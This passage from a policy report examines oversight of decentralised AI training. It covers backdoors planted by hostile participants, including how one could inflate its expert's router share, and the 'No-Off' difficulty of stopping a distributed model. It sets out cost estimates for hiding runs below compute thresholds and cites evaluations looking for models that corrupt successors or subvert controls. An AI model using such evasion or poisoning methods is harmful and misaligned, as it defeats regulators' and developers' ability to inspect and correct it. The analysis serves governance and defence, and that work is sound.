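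Each owner's expert is trained separately from other owners' experts, so removing one also removes what the model learned from that owner's data. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its results on unrelated tasks. Training the experts separately also did not reduce quality much. In a test with four experts, the model averaged 47.8 points, compared with 46.3 for a conventional model trained on the pooled data with the same amount of computation. With twice the computation, the conventional model reached 51.5.

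A verifier who noticed a strange behaviour could remove each of the seven private experts in turn and repeat the prompt. If removing one expert stopped the behaviour, that expert would probably be the cause, and leaving it out would fix the problem. After federated averaging, however, finding the cause could require repeating much of the training.

However, two experts might contain the same backdoor, perhaps because one party contributed both under different names. Removing only one of them would then leave the backdoor in place, and the verifier would have to try removing each of the 21 pairs. Removing experts also cannot help if the public model is poisoned, since every expert builds on it.

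The guarantee of complete removal is also slightly weaker if the developers optionally finish by tuning the router with all the experts present, because the other experts' router entries could retain a trace of the removed one. The router has only about a million numbers, so the trace is probably small, and repeating the tuning without the suspect expert should remove it.

Separate modules might also be easier to attack. In federated averaging, the honest updates dilute a hostile one, but here a hostile expert enters the model intact. Its owner also trains the numbers that determine its score. If the second expert's owner in the example above tripled those numbers, the expert's score would rise from 1 to 3 and its share of the output from 24% to 71%. The developers could limit the size of these numbers. Shi and colleagues studied control over data and did not test hostile owners or backdoors.

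### The "No-Off" problem

Long argues that decentralised training would make the most capable models safer overall. A version of his paper listed by the NeurIPS conference, *Position Paper*, also concludes that decentralised training "reduces rather than increases" the risk. He works for Pluralis, so he has an interest in this conclusion. In July 2024 he described Pluralis' goal as an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor to the large AI companies.

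He makes three main arguments. Shared ownership would keep a few companies or governments from controlling the best models and would reduce the pressure to race. A public design and a known mix of data would let users judge a model properly, which he says removes the whole risk of poisoned models. Because nobody could extract the full weights, nobody could privately strip out the safeguards, and changes would need many participants' approval.

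The second part claims too much, because a public recipe does not reveal that a participant has added a few poisoned passages of its own. The second part also conflicts with the third, since the memorisation scanner and similar tools need access to the weights, which Long wants to keep from everyone.

Long himself raises the most serious objection, which he calls the "No-Off Problem". A company can switch off its servers, but a model spread across a network keeps running as long as enough participants stay online. Participants may be earning money from the model, and new ones can replace those who leave.

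He writes that everyone would have to withdraw within a short time. This slightly overstates the requirement for a model split into stages, which stops once all the holders of any one stage have left. The SENTINEL tests used 16 stages, with eight participants holding each. In that layout, if each participant independently had a 50% chance of leaving, the model would still be complete about 94% of the time. If the chance were 90%, the model would almost certainly stop, unless someone had saved the missing layers. Nearly everyone would therefore still have to agree to leave.

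Better checking of the computation can make a dangerous training run harder to stop. Long suggests that outsiders could halt such a run by joining repeatedly and sending bad updates, at great expense. This method no longer works if the network can detect false work with little overhead and almost perfect accuracy, and he thinks physical disruption of communications might then be the only option left. The method would not work against a finished model in any case, because a model in use no longer accepts updates.

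Part of the problem applies to any model with public weights. Nobody can recall every downloaded copy of Covenant-72B, but the same is true of Meta's Llama models, which one company trained. Decentralisation makes the biggest difference for models that a single developer would otherwise have kept on its own servers.

Correcting a model may be as difficult as stopping it. If a verifier finds a backdoor, a single developer can withdraw the model, repair it and release a new version. In Long's network, the requirement for collective approval that blocks harmful fine-tuning could also block the repair, especially if participants earn more from the current version. A project could instead let any three of five known institutions stop or replace the model. It would also have to protect this arrangement, because anyone who gained control of three institutions could replace a sound model with a compromised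 one.

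## Oversight by regulators and outside evaluators

To have a model tested or withdrawn, a regulator must first know that the model exists, then find someone with the power to act and obtain the records that a verifier needs. For the largest models, this search usually starts with the training site, because frontier sites use so much electricity that analysts can track them by satellite and through the power grid. Training across many small sites removes that starting point. If the sites belong to different parties, the regulator may also not know whom to approach.

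### Hiding one developer's run in small sites

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimated what it would cost a well-funded developer to train a large model in secret. The estimate assumes that each site has at most the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips and a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection, and that the run can last up to two years. It also assumes that the authorities watch internet traffic, power use and satellite images, and inspect suspicious buildings.

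The 16-chip limit comes from a proposed international treaty that would make owners register any larger cluster and would ban pre-training above 10²⁴ operations. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 set its reporting limit for clusters about 6,000 times higher than the treaty's registration limit.

Spreading the chips out wastes some of their work. Rahman's model accounts for this in two steps:

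local-equivalent computation = operations performed × η

quality-adjusted computation = local-equivalent computation × χ

The efficiency η is the product of several factors, one for each source of loss. Training for many steps between exchanges usually lowers efficiency by 2% to 10%, and compressing the updates lowers it by about 1%. The largest loss generally comes from averaging many copies of the model that have drifted apart, which can leave between 15% and 90% of the efficiency. If a copy is too big for one site and must be split across several, compressing the intermediate results lowers efficiency further.

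The factor χ is needed because each site has little memory, which forces the developer to train a fairly small model on far more text than is ideal for its size. The extra computation improves that model less than it would improve a larger one.

The developer would need 34 sites with 16 GH200 chips each to reach 10²⁵ local-equivalent operations. With η at 0.37, the chips would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The model would also train on seven times the ideal amount of text, so it would only match a well-proportioned model trained in one place with 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The table gives this case and three others.

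| Local-equivalent operations | Sites | η | Quality-adjusted operations | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 0.15 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 0.39 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

The three round numbers are the limits in the proposed treaty, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. Rahman concludes that a determined developer could evade all three, and that the hidden models could be as capable as current frontier models. The table supports the first conclusion better than the second. The limits apply to the number of operations performed, so the developer would exceed them with even less hardware than the table gives. But the $3.8 billion run produces a model equivalent to one trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is Epoch AI's estimate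 for GPT-4, released in 2023. Better training methods since then would make the hidden model stronger than GPT-4, but they would improve competing models trained without concealment just as much.

The estimates for the larger runs are also uncertain. Rahman based the efficiency factors on experiments with at most 16 copies of models of up to 16 billion weights, and extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. The calculation also assumes the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good text and never needs to repeat any. Slow connections would also raise the cost sharply. At 10 megabits per second, the hardware for 10²⁵ operations would cost $2.8 billion instead of $31 million.

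This is a different problem from verifying a model trained by participants who don't trust each other. The developer in Rahman's scenario owns every site, can read all the data and can keep complete logs. If inspectors found the operation and obtained those logs, they could check the model about as well as any other single developer's. Covenant-72B's organisers advertised for participants, so a regulator could have found the run easily but would have had trouble learning who the participants were.

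### Countermeasures against hidden training

Rahman doubts that monitoring or restricting internet traffic would help much. The sites could reach 10²⁵ operations with less than 40 megabits per second each, below the average American household's upload speed of 57. Most traffic is encrypted, and a developer could vary its timing to look like ordinary use.

A registry of AI chips would work better, especially if the chips' locations could be verified. A server would send a chip a cryptographic challenge and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. But existing chips do not have this feature, and most owners could not add it later.

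Rahman also recommends that owners register any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Without this rule, a developer could use older A100 chips, which have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty of them stay under the limit on computing power but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory. The rule would reduce the largest model that fits on one unregistered site from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. A developer would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and the cost of a 10²⁵ run would rise by roughly half.

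More sites also mean more purchases to trace and more employees who might report the operation. Rahman therefore favours financial investigations, short-notice inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. The 10²⁶ run would need about 75,000 H100 chips, and a private company could hardly buy that many unnoticed. Rahman considers whistleblowing and the chip registry less effective against states.

Most of these measures would do little to stop a participant from planting a backdoor in an open run. An attacker needs only one place in the run and no accomplices, so there may be no large purchase to trace and nobody to report the attack. A chip registry could still help against Sybil attacks by showing that two identities use chips with the same owner. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed eight B200 chips, equal to about 18 H100s at the chip speeds Rahman uses. That is just above the level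 at which the proposed treaty would require owners to register their chips.

### Parties, places and whom to hold responsible

Kryś and colleagues classify training runs by the number of contributing parties and the number of sites where the computers are located. xAI trained Grok 3 alone at one site, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 alone across several. Many parties trained INTELLECT-1 across many sites. They give no example of many parties pooling their computers at one site, although that arrangement might suit a verifier, who could monitor all the machines together.

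The number of training sites mainly affects how easily a regulator can find a run, while the number of parties affects who is responsible for it. The grid leaves out how much control each party has. Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1 and decided who could join, so a regulator would have had an obvious company to contact. Kryś and colleagues warn that a peer-to-peer network with no coordinator might have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention", although no training protocol was fully decentralised when they wrote in 2025.

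They also warn about "compute structuring", in which a developer splits one run between several cloud companies so that none of them sees a job large enough to report, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. The companies could detect this by comparing how much data their customers exchange and with whom, but only if they share information. The pattern is harder to detect when communication is infrequent, as in INTELLECT-1, whose participants synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

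Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's first o1 models, similarly argues that if data centres must identify their largest customers, developers can use the published size threshold to decide how small to make each piece of a training run. Splitting a run this way gets around a limit for each customer or site. A limit on the total computation behind a model still applies, although the regulator may find it harder to prove that the pieces belong together.

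Training can be split across data centres with different owners, at least on a small scale, which the essay left open. Macrocosmos, for example, rented the 48 GPUs for Orion-100B from several providers.

### Whether the problem is pressing yet

In March 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, considered these fears overstated. Only about a dozen companies owned enough data centres to train a frontier model, even counting all their locations, so governments could simply track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers would notice customers who rented very large amounts of computing power. Anyone else would have to build data centres and lay a lot of fibre between them, which would be hard to hide.

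Later runs have weakened the argument about fibre but not the one about scale. The article's example of what the new methods could do was a model with 10 billion weights. A year after the article appeared, participants trained Covenant-72B, a model seven times that size, over ordinary internet connections. Training it took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of the EU's limit and less than 1/200 of California's. No public decentralised run has come near either law's limit.

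Decentralised runs may soon reach the EU's limit. A run would have to be about 21 times larger than Covenant-72B to reach it, which is less than the 30-fold growth at the low end of Epoch AI's range for decentralised networks. Hidden runs are harder to judge because a successful one would not appear on anyone's list. Rahman's estimates suggest that cost would not prevent a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations, but would probably prevent anyone except states and the largest companies from carrying out one of 10²⁶.

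The article also warned that reinforcement learning might change the situation because it requires less communication. INTELLECT-2, in which volunteers generated the answers, soon supported this. But Prime Intellect's own cluster did all the weight updates, so the run still had a central company responsible for it.

### Duties under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

According to Rahman's summary, the EU AI Act requires safety evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports, prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and sets penalties of up to $1 million.

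Under the EU's AI Act, the duties for a model fall on its provider. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Contributing computing power alone does not make someone a provider. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission adds that when a consortium has a model developed, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself.

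Covenant AI led the training of Covenant-72B, so it would be the natural candidate. The training used too little compute to trigger the duties that begin at 10²⁵ operations. But the Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ operations as a sign that a language model is general-purpose, and Covenant-72B used almost five times that. If Covenant AI counts as having placed the model on the EU market, it would have some basic duties, including providing a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

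California's definition depends less on who releases the model. SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, covers a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so it could reach an organiser whose own machines did none of the training. Whether it covers an ordinary participant is less clear, because the definition also refers to the computing power that the person has used or intends to use. Someone who supplied a twentieth of a 10²⁶-operation run could argue that they had used only 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

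The Californian penalties also apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Google would meet that condition wherever it trained a model, but a start-up that organised thousands of volunteers probably would not. The start-up would still have to publish a report about the model and report serious incidents, but it would face weaker consequences if it did neither.

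Splitting a run across a company's own sites changes none of these duties. In a joint run, however, the party with the legal duty may lack the evidence needed to carry it out. A coordinator can test the finished model for dangerous behaviour, but if it never sees the training data, it can only summarise what the participants tell it about the data. Known institutions could solve part of this by signing contracts to keep logs, describe their data accurately and admit an auditor. Anonymous participants could make the same promises, but the coordinator would have nobody to sue if they broke them.

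Limits based on computation also miss many of the models in which researchers have planted backdoors. Three hospitals that fine-tuned a small chat model together would probably fall under medical and privacy rules instead, which were not written to address hostile weight updates.

### Evaluators inside companies

Legal responsibility gives a regulator someone to question, but an evaluator also needs to see how the model was made. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version is not enough, because a misaligned model could cause harm inside the company before release, for instance by trying to corrupt its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model does not cover.

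For this reason, AI companies have recently begun to give outside evaluators internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what qualifies.

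Access this deep can lead evaluators to a different conclusion from the company's. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact unpublished information from the review, and METR could disclose any redactions.

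OpenAI has made narrower agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it names as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company offers them model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of an earlier promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

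Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site with a handful of models and says that the assessors' access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

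Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo could not reach a definite finding. A single developer can therefore allow thorough verification or restrict it.

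### Evaluating a run with no central office

Evaluators need less permission to examine an open run. Anyone can download and test Covenant-72B, and search its public pre-training text, without signing an agreement or submitting a report for redaction. Other evaluators can repeat the tests on the same weights. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, whom EconoTimes quotes on embedded evaluation, notes that reproducing a test may require this kind of access.

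An evaluator of a decentralised training run has no central place to ask for other information about it. At Anthropic, METR's staff can look up how the company monitored a model and ask the people who did it. In Covenant-72B, each participant kept its own logs, if any, and an evaluator who found a strange update might have only a blockchain identity to contact. Nobody could order that participant to explain its data or keep its records. The organisers could have required logs as a condition of joining, but a dishonest participant could have invented them.

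Most real runs fall between these cases, because a company does part of the work centrally. An evaluator could have joined Covenant AI while it fine-tuned Covenant-72B, or Pluralis while its machines did the averaging for Pluralis-8B. That would have covered the steps where a single party had the most influence over the model, but not what the other participants did on their own machines.

In a federation of three hospitals, each hospital controls access to its own staff and offices, so an evaluator would need three agreements. If one hospital refused, a third of the participants would go unexamined. If the hospitals used secure aggregation, the evaluator could not examine that hospital's individual updates instead.

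Embedded evaluation is also expensive. OpenAI covers the computing costs of Transluce's pilot and supplies the devices and workspace, while Transluce takes no payment for its work. A volunteer network may have nobody to provide any of this. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and access. Public funding could also pay for an evaluator of an open run, but the evaluator would still need participants' consent to inspect their machines.
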